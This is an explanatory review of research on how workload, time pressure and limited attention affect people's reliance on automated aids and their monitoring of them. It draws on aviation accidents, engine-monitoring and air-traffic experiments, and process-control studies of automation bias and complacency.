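# How Workload, Time Pressure and Limited Monitoring Capacity Change Reliance on Automated Advice

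## How reliance, workload and monitoring are defined and measured

Relying on automated advice means acting on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Pilots rely on autopilots to hold their altitude, doctors rely on software that marks suspicious scans, and programmers rely on coding agents whose commands they approve. Most of these people have other work to do when the output arrives. Since the 1970s, psychologists and engineers have studied whether that other work, or time pressure, leads people to accept more wrong advice or ignore more good advice, and how it affects the amount of checking they do.

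Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, describe a simple example of the problem, an accident near Miami in December 1972. The crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was preparing to land on a clear night when a landing-gear light failed to come on. Air traffic control sent the aircraft west at 2,000 feet, and the autopilot flew while the crew worked on the fault. The captain and first officer removed the lamp and then struggled to reassemble the fitting. Meanwhile, the autopilot disengaged without anyone in the cockpit noticing, and the aircraft began to descend in a slow spiral. An altitude chime sounded, and a radar operator who saw the descent radioed an ambiguous question, but the crew never noticed the loss of height and flew into the ground.

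The Miami crew was distracted by a lamp, whereas the crew of a Texas International DC-9 taking off from Denver had too little time. At about 150 knots, just as the nose was due to lift, the control column began to shake, which is the warning of a stall. Airspeed and pitch were normal, and both pilots had met false stall warnings on takeoff before. With a split second to choose, they aborted the takeoff and overran the runway, severely damaging the aircraft and injuring some passengers. The warning was false, but Wiener and Curry do not blame the pilots for heeding it, since the alternative was to carry on in a plane that might not fly. Accepting wrong advice is an error by definition, but it can still be a reasonable decision under uncertainty.

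### Workload, time pressure and monitoring capacity

Workload is the combined demand that a person's current tasks place on them. Time pressure exists when a person has less time for a decision than they would choose to take.

One tradition treats workload and time pressure as a single quantity. *Measurement of Workload*, an appendix on soldiers' tasks, defines cognitive workload as the time a task requires divided by the time available, with overload beginning when the ratio passes 1. Suppose that checking an alert takes 30 seconds and an operator has 60. Adding a second 30-second task raises the ratio from 0.5 to 1, and so does cutting the available time to 30 seconds. But an operator with two tasks can put off the check or glance back and forth, while an operator with one task and half the time can only check faster, check less or not check at all. We therefore can't learn much about the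 effects of deadlines just from an experiment that varies the number of tasks. Another weakness of the ratio is that skilled people do several things at once, so their task times overlap and can't simply be added up.

Other definitions of workload are based on attention rather than time. Gopher and Donchin (1986), cited in *A Review of the Mental Workload Literature*, define workload as the difference between the processing capacity a task requires and the capacity available at the time. By extension, monitoring capacity is the attention a person has left for checking an automated system after attending to other tasks. It is likely to be small often, because operators generally put monitoring second to tasks that an event forces on them, according to Wiener and Curry. They had seen pilots concentrate on lateral navigation during a difficult manoeuvre and stop controlling airspeed.

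Researchers measure workload in three main ways. They can count the tasks they have set. They can add a small second task and see how far performance on it drops, since a more demanding main task should leave less attention for it. They can also ask participants to rate their workload, usually with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, performance and frustration. NASA computes the overall score as a weighted average of the six ratings. Respondents set the weights by judging, for each pair of scales, which one contributed more to the load. Many researchers skip the weighting to save time, but *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for keeping it because the full version gave more insight with a reasonable burden on participants.

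The third scale of the NASA-TLX, temporal demand, measures how hurried people feel, so a deadline and an extra task can both raise the overall score. Readers can't tell from that score alone which one raised it. When a study reports only "high workload" on the NASA-TLX, they also need to know what the experimenters changed.

### Relying too much and too little

Overreliance means accepting an aid's output when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right. These terms correspond roughly to *misuse* and *disuse*, two of the four categories that Parasuraman and Riley distinguished in 1997. They defined misuse as overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions, and disuse as neglect or underuse, which they said was commonly caused by repeated false alarms. The other two categories were *use*, in which a person voluntarily switches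 automation on or off, and *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on the people who must work with it. These broad categories suit the study of how a pilot or plant operator works with a system over months. Experiments on AI advice usually score each decision separately, so the narrower definitions of overreliance and underreliance work better for interpreting their results.

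Reliance is also different from trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and point out that other factors intervene between the two. Operators may trust an aid and intend to use it but not have enough time to engage it. Workload might have this kind of effect, and a questionnaire about trust would miss it.

Behavioural measures can also mislead. The overall acceptance rate, the share of cases in which a person follows the aid's advice, rises when people accept more good advice and also when they accept more bad advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on human decisions with AI and make this objection to measuring how often people agree with the AI or how often they switch their answer after seeing its advice. Researchers have to measure separately how much of the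 wrong advice people accept and how much of the right advice they reject.

Even split rates are ambiguous, because someone who would have answered wrongly anyway counts as overreliant when the aid gives the same wrong answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments dealt with this by asking participants for an answer before showing the advice. Measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 then count only the cases where that initial answer and the advice disagree. They record how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite incorrect advice. This reduces the ambiguity but is poorly suited to studying time pressure, because it makes participants form an independent answer, a step they might skip when hurried. Nearly all the participants in these experiments were laypeople or crowd workers with no professional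 stake in the task.

Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of advice of 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It also does not account for whether the advice was good, so a rise under time pressure could be a change for better or worse.

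### How more reliance can raise or lower accuracy

An example with invented numbers shows why. The task has 100 yes/no cases, so anyone who rejects an aid's wrong answer ends up with the right one. One aid is right in 80 cases and the other in 95.

| Aid right in | Person | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Unhurried | 76 | 12 | 8 | 84 |
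| 80 | Hurried | 80 | 18 | 2 | 82 |
| 95 | Unhurried | 90 | 3 | 2 | 92 |
| 95 | Hurried | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95 |

Hurry makes people accept more answers from both aids. With the weaker aid, their score falls by two points because they accept four more right answers but six more wrong ones. With the stronger aid, it rises by three points because they accept five more right answers and two more wrong ones.

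The unhurried person is nearly the same checker in both cases, accepting 60% of the wrong answers and rejecting about 5% of the right ones. What differs is the aid's reliability, the share of cases in which its output is correct. Write *r* for reliability, *u* for the share of right answers rejected and *o* for the share of wrong answers accepted. Then

accuracy = *r*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *o*)

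Someone who accepts everything scores *r*. A checker with *u* at 5% and *o* at 60% gets the same score when 0.05*r* = 0.40(1 − *r*), or when *r* is about 89%. This person's checking improves on the aid alone when *r* is lower than that, but does more harm than good when *r* is higher, at least if all mistakes are equally serious.

Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are often not equally serious. The hurried person with the stronger aid scores 95 but catches none of the aid's five errors, while the unhurried person scores 92 and catches two. If accepting an error means missing a tumour and rejecting a right answer means only a second look, 92 may be the better result. So when a study finds that load made people more accepting of advice, we also need to know how reliable the aid was and how serious each kind of mistake is to tell whether load did any harm.

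### Missed failures and false warnings

Many aids give no answer to accept or reject. An alarm is silent nearly all the time, and an autopilot flies the aircraft itself. For such aids, researchers distinguish omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, from commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong warning or recommendation. A nurse who overlooks a dangerous drug combination because the software raised no alert makes an omission error. The Denver crew made a commission error when it aborted its takeoff.

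The habits behind such errors are called automation bias and automation complacency. Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing other information. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than is warranted, so that its failures are noticed late or not at all. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* links incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Its participants ran a simulated process-control plant, some with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, so that they came to depend on it before its first failure. However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that date, concludes that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

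The standard measure of monitoring is the detection rate, the number of automation failures a person notices divided by the number that occur. Researchers often record the time to detection as well. A low detection rate doesn't distinguish someone who failed to look from someone who looked and did not understand. It is also weak evidence of complacency without an estimate of how much checking was warranted. If a system fails once in a thousand hours and other tasks are pressing, a sensible operator will check it rarely and sometimes miss a failure.

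### Where the question came from

Concerns about complacency first arose in aviation, from accident reports and from people who trained pilots. Wiener and Curry reproduce a letter from an airline's flight training manager, who thought that automation had "a tendency to breed inactivity or complacency". Good first officers showed this tendency after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011, when they returned to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains. The airline doubled their en-route training time. *Human factors of the high technology cockpit* reports that many pilots also feared complacency would affect their own performance, even though the equipment was highly reliable.

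Reports of this kind could not establish a cause. A crew that missed a failure might have been overloaded, bored, badly trained or unlucky. Wiener and Curry therefore called for research into whether additional workload, on top of complex monitoring, improves or degrades the monitoring, and into when operators check whether an alarm is valid. They also suspected that an intermediate level of reliability might be especially dangerous, because it would give an impression of high reliability and leave the operator unprepared for a failure. The laboratory work available to them dealt mostly with simple perception, such as noticing a light.

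Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought the job itself made monitoring difficult. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Yet vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can signal faults, but someone has to notice when an alarm is broken, and operators will not closely watch a system that has run acceptably for a long time. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, the computer is there because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and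 can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. An aid that needs a lot of checking may therefore increase the workload of someone who is already busy.

Her main argument, though, concerns an operator with too little to do. Wiener and Curry wrote that if pilots monitor badly, the reason appears to be that they must watch many systems while performing other duties. The two explanations call for opposite remedies, since a bored operator might do better with more work and an overloaded one with less. The first experimental evidence on complacency supported Wiener and Curry's explanation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their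 only task.

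## Engine monitoring with one task or three

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments on a desktop flight simulation. In the first, 24 people did three tasks at the same time. They used a joystick to hold a drifting target in the centre of a window. They kept the fuel in two main tanks at a set level by switching on pumps that drew from supply tanks, and occasionally a pump stopped working for a minute. They also watched four gauges showing the temperature and pressure of the engines.

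Software did most of the gauge monitoring. From time to time a gauge malfunctioned, and its pointer shifted away from the middle of the scale. The software usually detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the shifted pointer and press the key for that gauge. After ten seconds the pointer returned to normal by itself, so a participant busy with the fuel pumps might never learn of the fault.

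Each person completed four 30-minute sessions of three ten-minute blocks, with 16 malfunctions in each block. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on the experiment, describes the design in detail. For one group, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) for half of this group and nine (56%) for the other half. For the second group, reliability switched between the two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to focus on the tracking and the fuel, but warned that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

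People whose software had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those with alternating reliability detected 82%. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes but diverged after that. The experimenters had predicted this from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people who repeatedly encounter something in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop re-examining it.

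The gap greatly affected how many malfunctions went uncorrected. Over two blocks, one at each level of reliability, the software corrected 23 of 32 malfunctions and left nine to the person. Someone who catches 82% of those nine brings the total corrected to about 95%, compared with about 81% for someone who catches 33%.

In the final 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the software off to simulate a complete breakdown. The constant-reliability group began to detect more malfunctions but never reached the other group's level.

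### Why the single-task experiment matters

Everyone in the first experiment had three tasks, so the difference between 33% and 82% is an effect of the pattern of reliability and isn't evidence about load. The second experiment tested load by having 16 other people watch the gauges with no other task. They detected nearly all the failures, whether reliability was constant or alternating. The shifted pointers must therefore have been easy enough to see, and constant reliability alone was not enough to make people miss them.

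Having three tasks was not enough to cause poor detection either. Before the first experiment, participants practised all three tasks for ten minutes without the software and detected most malfunctions. Detection was poor only when people had both other work and software that seemed to be taking care of the gauges.

This comparison can't separate the effect of having more to do from the effect of being told what matters most. During practice, the experimenters asked participants to give all three tasks equal attention, but afterwards they told them to focus on the two tasks other than engine monitoring. Some of the fall in detection may come from people following that instruction. Real operators get similar instructions, though, since a company that automates a task usually does so to free people for something else.

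The group with alternating reliability had the same workload, detected more than twice as many failures, and did just as well at tracking and fuel management, so the three tasks must have left people with some attention to spare. The other group could presumably have watched the gauges more closely with little loss on the other tasks. Monitoring was still possible under this load, but people had other things to attend to, and those who had come to see the software as predictable neglected the gauges.

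A separate experiment in the 1992 report changed the workload by less. Again, 24 people had three tasks, but software took over one task completely for ten minutes at a time, leaving two to do by hand. People relieved of tracking or fuel management responded faster to faults on the gauges. Their accuracy also rose, though the evidence for that was borderline, and the benefit shrank with practice. Participants monitored the automated task only loosely. When asked afterwards about small irregularities that the experimenters had planted in it, they reported 50% of those in tracking, 40% of those in gauge monitoring and 25% of those in fuel management.

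### An earlier experiment without competing tasks

Four years before the engine-monitoring article, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) looked for complacency in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* and found very little. Their 40 students spent two hours at a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft on two flight paths, and had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half the students had an aid that pointed out such pairs. It missed one pair midway through the first half-hour and another near the end of the session.

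The 20 students with the aid detected 35 of the 40 pairs it missed, and those without it detected 36 of the same 40. The aid slowed students down at its first failure, when those who had it took an average of 28 seconds to spot the pair, compared with 14 seconds for those without it. At the second failure the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the opposite, that students would depend on the aid increasingly as the session went on.

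They suggested that the students had taken their backup role seriously and made an effort to stay attentive. The 1993 results point to another explanation, that nothing drew the students' attention away from the radar screen. Their only other duty was to report when three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, and looking for the Xs meant reading the same altitude figures they had to compare to find a conflict. In the flight simulation, tracking and fuel management drew people's attention to other parts of the display.

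The radar experiment also bears on whether operators miss failures because they have too little to do. By the end, the students' ratings of their own boredom had risen from about 3 to 6 on a nine-point scale. Students without the aid took an average of 20 seconds to find a pair in the first hour and 30 seconds in the second, and every miss in either group came in the last half-hour. This fits Bainbridge's warning about how long people can keep watch. However, the aid did not make the problem worse. With only two failures per student, a moderate effect could have gone undetected, but one as large as the gap between 33% and near-perfect detection would have been hard to miss.

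### When the aid fails only once

Software that misses two to seven faults every ten minutes is much less reliable than anything in a working cockpit. People might behave differently with an aid that almost never fails, either because they would trust it more or because a failure would stand out.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the engine-monitoring software fail only once in a session. Most people noticed the failure when monitoring the gauges was their only task, but only about half of those who also had to handle tracking and fuel management did. The effect of load therefore occurs even when failures are rare.

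| Experiment | Tasks | Failures of the aid | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thackray and Touchstone | Radar screen only | 2 in two hours | 87.5% of failures |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Gauges only | Constant or alternating reliability | Nearly all failures |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Gauges, tracking, fuel | 2 and 7 per ten minutes, alternating | 82% of failures |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Gauges, tracking, fuel | 2 or 7 per ten minutes, constant | 33% of failures |
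| Molloy and Parasuraman | Gauges, tracking, fuel | 1 per session | About half of people |

The last row counts people and the others count failures, so we shouldn't conclude that people with three tasks monitor better when failures are rare. Someone who catches the first failure may well miss most of the next 20.

Other experiments suggest that rarer failures make monitoring worse. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, and tested whether they noticed a single automation failure over three sessions. Detection was much poorer when the system's reliability was close to that of real equipment. It also fell as people gained experience with the system, and it was lower for displays that took more thought to check. The demands of the monitoring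 itself therefore had a large effect, but everyone in these studies also had to fly, so the results don't show how well people would have monitored without that task.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) went back to the design of the original experiment and again found that people were more complacent with a highly reliable aid. Participants were also more complacent when nobody had explained the aid's behaviour to them. This suggests that some people stop checking because they don't know when the aid is likely to fail, a problem that is easier to fix than a lack of attention.

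### Display position, inexperience and lack of practice

*Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) reviews a series of follow-up experiments, one of which tested whether people monitored the gauges poorly because they were at the edge of the screen. Moving the gauges to the centre did not improve detection. The experimenters concluded that people were failing to attend to the gauges, not merely failing to look at them. Researchers have since examined this claim with recordings of eye movements.

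*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners. The participants in the 1993 study were not pilots, but pilots also monitored poorly when Singh and others gave them the same simulation. Similarly, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found that experienced air traffic controllers were more likely to spot a conflict between aircraft when they had no aid than when they had one that missed it.

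This evidence shows that professionals become complacent when they have several things to do, but hardly any of it compares professionals under light and heavy loads, so we don't know whether expertise makes people less sensitive to load. A pilot's skills may also transfer poorly to a simulation with four gauges and a joystick. An experienced pilot would know which engine faults are likely on a particular aircraft, but in the simulation faults came at unpredictable times and were spread evenly over the gauges.

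Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group practiced all three tasks manually for 30 minutes and another for 60 minutes. The longer practice did not reduce complacency, as it should have if people miss failures because they are struggling with unfamiliar tasks. Constant reliability still led to worse monitoring than variable reliability. A later series of studies from 2005 found the same whether the longer practice was by hand or with the automation. Feedback on performance did not affect detection either.

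In the 2005 series, people with longer training rated their workload as lower but did not detect significantly more failures. If feeling busy were what stopped people from checking, they should have checked more. A better explanation is that practice made the tracking and fuel tasks easier, but people had no particular reason to spend the attention they saved on the gauges. Of their three tasks, tracking and fuel management still needed constant input, while engine monitoring seemed to need none. A low score on a workload questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that operators are monitoring well.

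An extra half-hour of practice is very little compared with a pilot's career. But Bailey and Scerbo's result suggests that more time would not necessarily help, because the longer people use a system that almost always works, the less reason they have to check it.

### How reliable an aid must be to help

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable a diagnostic aid must be to be useful. They used 20 studies of aids that judge the state of something, such as whether an engine has a fault, and compared how people performed with and without each aid. They then fitted a line relating the aid's benefit to its reliability. On this line, the benefit was zero at about 70% reliability, and below that people tended to do worse with an aid than without one.

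The 70% threshold has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the true value could be anywhere between 56% and 84%. An aid that is right 80% of the time is therefore probably, but not certainly, worth having. Engineers should treat 70% as a rough warning level and test how people perform with and without their own aid.

Wickens and Dixon also found that reliability affected performance more strongly when workload was high. They inferred that busy people choose to depend on an imperfect aid in order to save their attention for other tasks. A simple model shows why this makes the threshold more important. Suppose a person leaves a share *d* of decisions to the aid and makes the rest alone. If the aid is right with probability *r* and the person with probability *h*, then compared with working unaided

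change in accuracy = *d*(*r* − *h*)

If people rely more on an aid when their workload is heavy, the workload increases both the benefit of a good aid and the harm from a bad one. For example, a person who is right 70% of the time might leave 30% of decisions to the aid under a light workload and 90% under a heavy one. If the aid is right only half the time, relying on it lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points under the light workload and 18 under the heavy one. If the aid is right 90% of the time, relying on it raises accuracy by the same amounts.

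But load also affects *h*. If the same person is right only 60% of the time when busy, an aid that is right 65% of the time improves on their own judgement, even though it would make them less accurate when they have time to think. The threshold in this model is the person's own accuracy, so there is no reason to expect it to be the same for every task and level of load. The model also leaves out any benefit to the person's other work. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, found that people who had to detect threats in images while tracking a target accepted some loss of accuracy to give more attention to the tracking, which may be sensible if the tracking matters more.

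People adjust to how reliable an aid is, but not always enough. Schuler pooled the results of earlier experiments and found that the more often an aid's silence was correct, the more often people accepted it without checking. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but may keep depending on it below about 75% reliability, even when ignoring it would be better.

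The engine-monitoring experiment appears to be an example of this. Software that caught only 56% of malfunctions was at the bottom of Wickens and Dixon's range, yet people using it missed failures about as often as people using software that caught 87.5%. With roughly six people at each reliability level, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference. Participants in May and colleagues' (1993) study did detect more failures when reliability was lower, but even with the least reliable aids, they detected fewer than when they worked by hand.

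### What improved detection

Varying the software's reliability had the largest effect of anything tried in these experiments, but it isn't a practical remedy, because no airline would make good equipment less reliable for ten minutes at a time to keep its pilots alert.

A more realistic option is to hand the task back to the operator for a while. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy (1993), in which the software caught 87.5% of malfunctions throughout. After 40 minutes, one group had to monitor the gauges by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had detected fewer than 55% of failures by then had to. A tone and a message gave 30 seconds' warning. Once the software took over again, both groups detected more of its failures than before. The 1992 report suggests that such switches are fairly safe, since people who went back to doing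 a task by hand after ten minutes of automation performed about as well as people who had never had automation.

However, this remedy adds to workload while it lasts. Ten minutes of manual monitoring is easy to schedule in a laboratory, but a crew in bad weather or heavy traffic may be least able to take on another task when their monitoring is worst. If operators are monitoring badly because they are overloaded, a system that responds by handing work back to them could make the overload worse.

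Researchers have also tried to train people to divide their attention better. In variable-priority training, the instructor changes the emphasis from one practice period to the next, so a trainee might put tracking first for a few minutes and then the gauges. In ordinary practice, trainees are asked to give the tasks equal attention throughout, so they get little experience of shifting it deliberately. Variable-priority training reduced complacency, but less than varying the reliability of the software did. It is still more useful to most employers, because they can change their training without changing the equipment.

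### Differences between people

Individuals differed widely in ways that average detection rates don't show. About half of Molloy and Parasuraman's busy participants caught the single failure, although they all had the same tasks. In Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment, the times students took to notice the aid's first miss had a standard deviation of 19 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for students looking for the same conflict without an aid. A few very slow responses account for much of the higher average in the aided group. The aid may have made some students much less watchful and had little effect on the others.

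In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire to identify people who are prone to complacency. Its 20 items cover attitudes to everyday automation, such as cash machines and cruise control. People answer it consistently, with an internal consistency of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.87 between scores from two sittings. But this doesn't prove that the scale predicts how someone will monitor an engine. Its developers thought a complacent attitude would affect behaviour only when combined with another factor, such as high workload, fatigue, unfamiliar equipment or poor crew communication.

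*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) gives some evidence that such attitudes matter. People who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and who used it more often, were worse at monitoring. But the scale used to measure these attitudes is a poor basis for choosing operators. It includes questions about cash machines, several of its items ask about technology that few people still use, and later researchers have disagreed about which attitudes it measures. The experiments give much stronger evidence about the effect of operators' other tasks.

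## Eye movements and checking records: how monitoring falls

People who miss a failure may be looking elsewhere, looking at the right display without taking it in, or noticing the problem and trusting the machine anyway. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by recording where people look and which readings they call up. They are testing whether people shift their attention from the automated task to tasks they must do themselves, such as tracking and fuel management in the engine-monitoring experiments.

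### Where air traffic controllers looked

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied experienced controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a planned system in which controllers and pilots would share decisions. An aid warned the controllers of conflicts between aircraft. While it was reliable, they performed better and had a lower workload.

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the controllers who missed a conflict when the aid failed had looked at the radar less than when they were working manually. Those who caught it had looked no less than during manual work. The comparison with manual work makes it unlikely that the first group were simply people who seldom look at the radar. It doesn't prove that looking less caused them to miss the conflict, since a controller who had stopped thinking actively about the traffic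 might both look less and miss it.

The experiment also compared work with and without the aid, not light and heavy traffic. A reliable aid reduced the controllers' workload, so they probably had more attention available for the radar, and some of them used that attention for something else.

An aid can also take attention away from the radar even when it works properly. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tried to explain why aircraft over Sweden had come too close together in 2011 and 2012 even though the conflict detection tool was working as designed. They tracked controllers' eye movements in the field and suggest that examining the tool's possible conflicts may leave controllers less time to search for conflicts themselves. Bainbridge similarly pointed out that checking a computer is itself work. Less time spent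 on the radar therefore isn't always a sign of too much faith in the aid.

### Missing a failure in plain view

People can miss failures even when the automated display is where they are already looking, which suggests that looking elsewhere is not the only cause. Singh (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the engine gauges to the centre of the screen without improving detection. People could still look past the central gauges to the tracking window beside them, so Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) laid the gauges over the tracking task. Anyone following the target then had the gauges in view, but people still missed failures.

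People can therefore look at something on a display without noticing it, an effect that psychologists have seen in other settings and call inattentional blindness. This limits what we can learn from the controllers' eye movements. A controller who never looks at two converging aircraft can't see the conflict, but one who does look may still miss it, and the eye tracker will record the same glance as it would for a controller who understood it.

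The overlay has its own weakness, because a moving target on top of four gauges clutters the display. A better test would record which information people looked at and then ask them what they had seen. Researchers in Berlin did this with a simulated life-support system.

### Which readings operators checked

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to supervise the air supply of a spacecraft and analysed the results of 23. The system normally ran by itself, but valves sometimes leaked or jammed and sensors broke. An aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps to deal with it. The students had to order the right repair. Throughout, they also had to write down one reading every minute and click a symbol that appeared about once a minute. The experimenters did not vary this load.

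Before accepting a diagnosis, students could check it against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the past four minutes. The simulation hid each reading until a student clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds, so each check left a record. The experimenters had worked out in advance which readings were relevant to each diagnosis, so they could compare those with the readings students checked.

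On average, the students checked 60% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it. These students had checked 49% of the relevant readings in the earlier faults, compared with 89% for those who rejected the wrong diagnosis. People who check less are thus more likely to follow wrong advice. But 20% of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

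Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, looked more closely at this last group. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students used a newer version of the simulation. Fourteen had no aid. The others had an aid that named the fault, one that also listed the necessary actions, or one that carried out the actions once the student agreed. This time the experimenters separated the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis from those that were only relevant.

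Over three 40-minute blocks, students checked fewer of the relevant readings but still checked about 93% of the necessary ones. They were learning which checks they could drop, which Manzey and colleagues call an optimization. The total number of checks alone would have made this look like growing complacency.

Students skipped more of the necessary checks when checking took more work. They completed 98% of the necessary checks when a diagnosis needed only two readings, but 91% when they also had to intervene in the system to rule out another fault. The shortfall was largest among students whose aid carried out the repairs, most of whom looked at the readings but skipped the interventions. These students also ordered the correct repair in 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the other two aided groups, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. The students who checked least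 also reported the largest drop in workload, so overload can't be the only reason people skip checks.

The aid then gave its first wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had checked all the necessary readings. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the diagnosis, while those who accepted it went through them at their usual pace.

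That pattern suggests the second group had looked without taking in what they saw, but they might also have noticed the contradiction and quickly dismissed it. In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, and six of them had skipped necessary readings. The other five had checked them all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

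By contrast, only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could not recall everything they had checked. Eleven people are too few to show how common each kind of error is, but only one of them had weighed the evidence and agreed with the machine. In nearly all the other cases, the student had not given the evidence enough attention to weigh it.

### What experience of failures changed

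Telling people that an aid may fail is much easier than letting them see it fail. Bahner and colleagues tested whether a warning works as well. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. Half then trained with an aid that raised an alarm for only eight of ten faults, and the experimenters made sure these students learned about the two misses. The other half trained with an aid that worked every time.

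In the main session, the students who had experienced misses checked more readings while no alarm was sounding, about 19 a minute compared with 14 for those who had only received the warning. When the aid first failed to raise an alarm, 18% of the students who had experienced misses made an omission error, compared with 80% of the warned students. At the aid's second miss, the figures were 18% and 22%. Experiencing a single real failure had brought the warned students' error rate almost down to that of the other group.

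The training did not change how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups checked them equally loosely and were about equally likely to follow the wrong one. In an earlier experiment by the Berlin group, by contrast, wrong diagnoses in training led people to check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to watch more closely when the aid was silent. Operators apparently learn to distrust the function that failed rather than the whole aid. Training would therefore have to include failures of every function that matters.

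People who have seen an aid fail can keep checking it more even after their trust ratings suggest they have forgotten the failure. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, some students met a wrong diagnosis at the start of a two-hour session. Over the next 20 correct diagnoses, they checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had not seen the aid fail, and the difference did not shrink. Across the whole experiment, 2 of the 44 students with an early failure accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 without one. The session was short, though, so we don't know whether the benefit would last through months of reliable service.

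### How often an operator should check

Calling people complacent implies that they check too little, so there must be a right amount of checking. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that experimenters had inferred poor monitoring from missed failures without working out how well a perfect monitor would have done. Someone with several displays cannot look at all of them at once, so even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher must therefore calculate the optimal rate of checking, record the actual rate and find that it is lower. Moray and Inagaki called monitoring at the optimal rate eutactic, monitoring more often than that sceptical, and monitoring less often complacent.

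The engine-monitoring experiment of 1993 shows why the objection matters. If people glanced at the gauges at regular intervals and always recognised a fault during the ten seconds it was showing, someone who glanced every 30 seconds would catch a third of the faults, and someone who glanced every 12 seconds would catch about 83%. These are almost exactly the detection rates of the two groups, 33% and 82%. A glance every 30 seconds might be careless or sensible, depending on how much each glance disrupted the tracking and how much a missed fault mattered, but the experimenters did not assign a value to either.

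A simple model illustrates how to calculate the optimal checking rate. Suppose an operator checks a system every *T* minutes, and each check reduces performance on other tasks by *c* units. Failures arrive at random at a rate of *f* per minute, and each causes a loss of *L* of the same units for every minute it goes unnoticed. The operator learns of a failure only by checking, and a check always reveals it.

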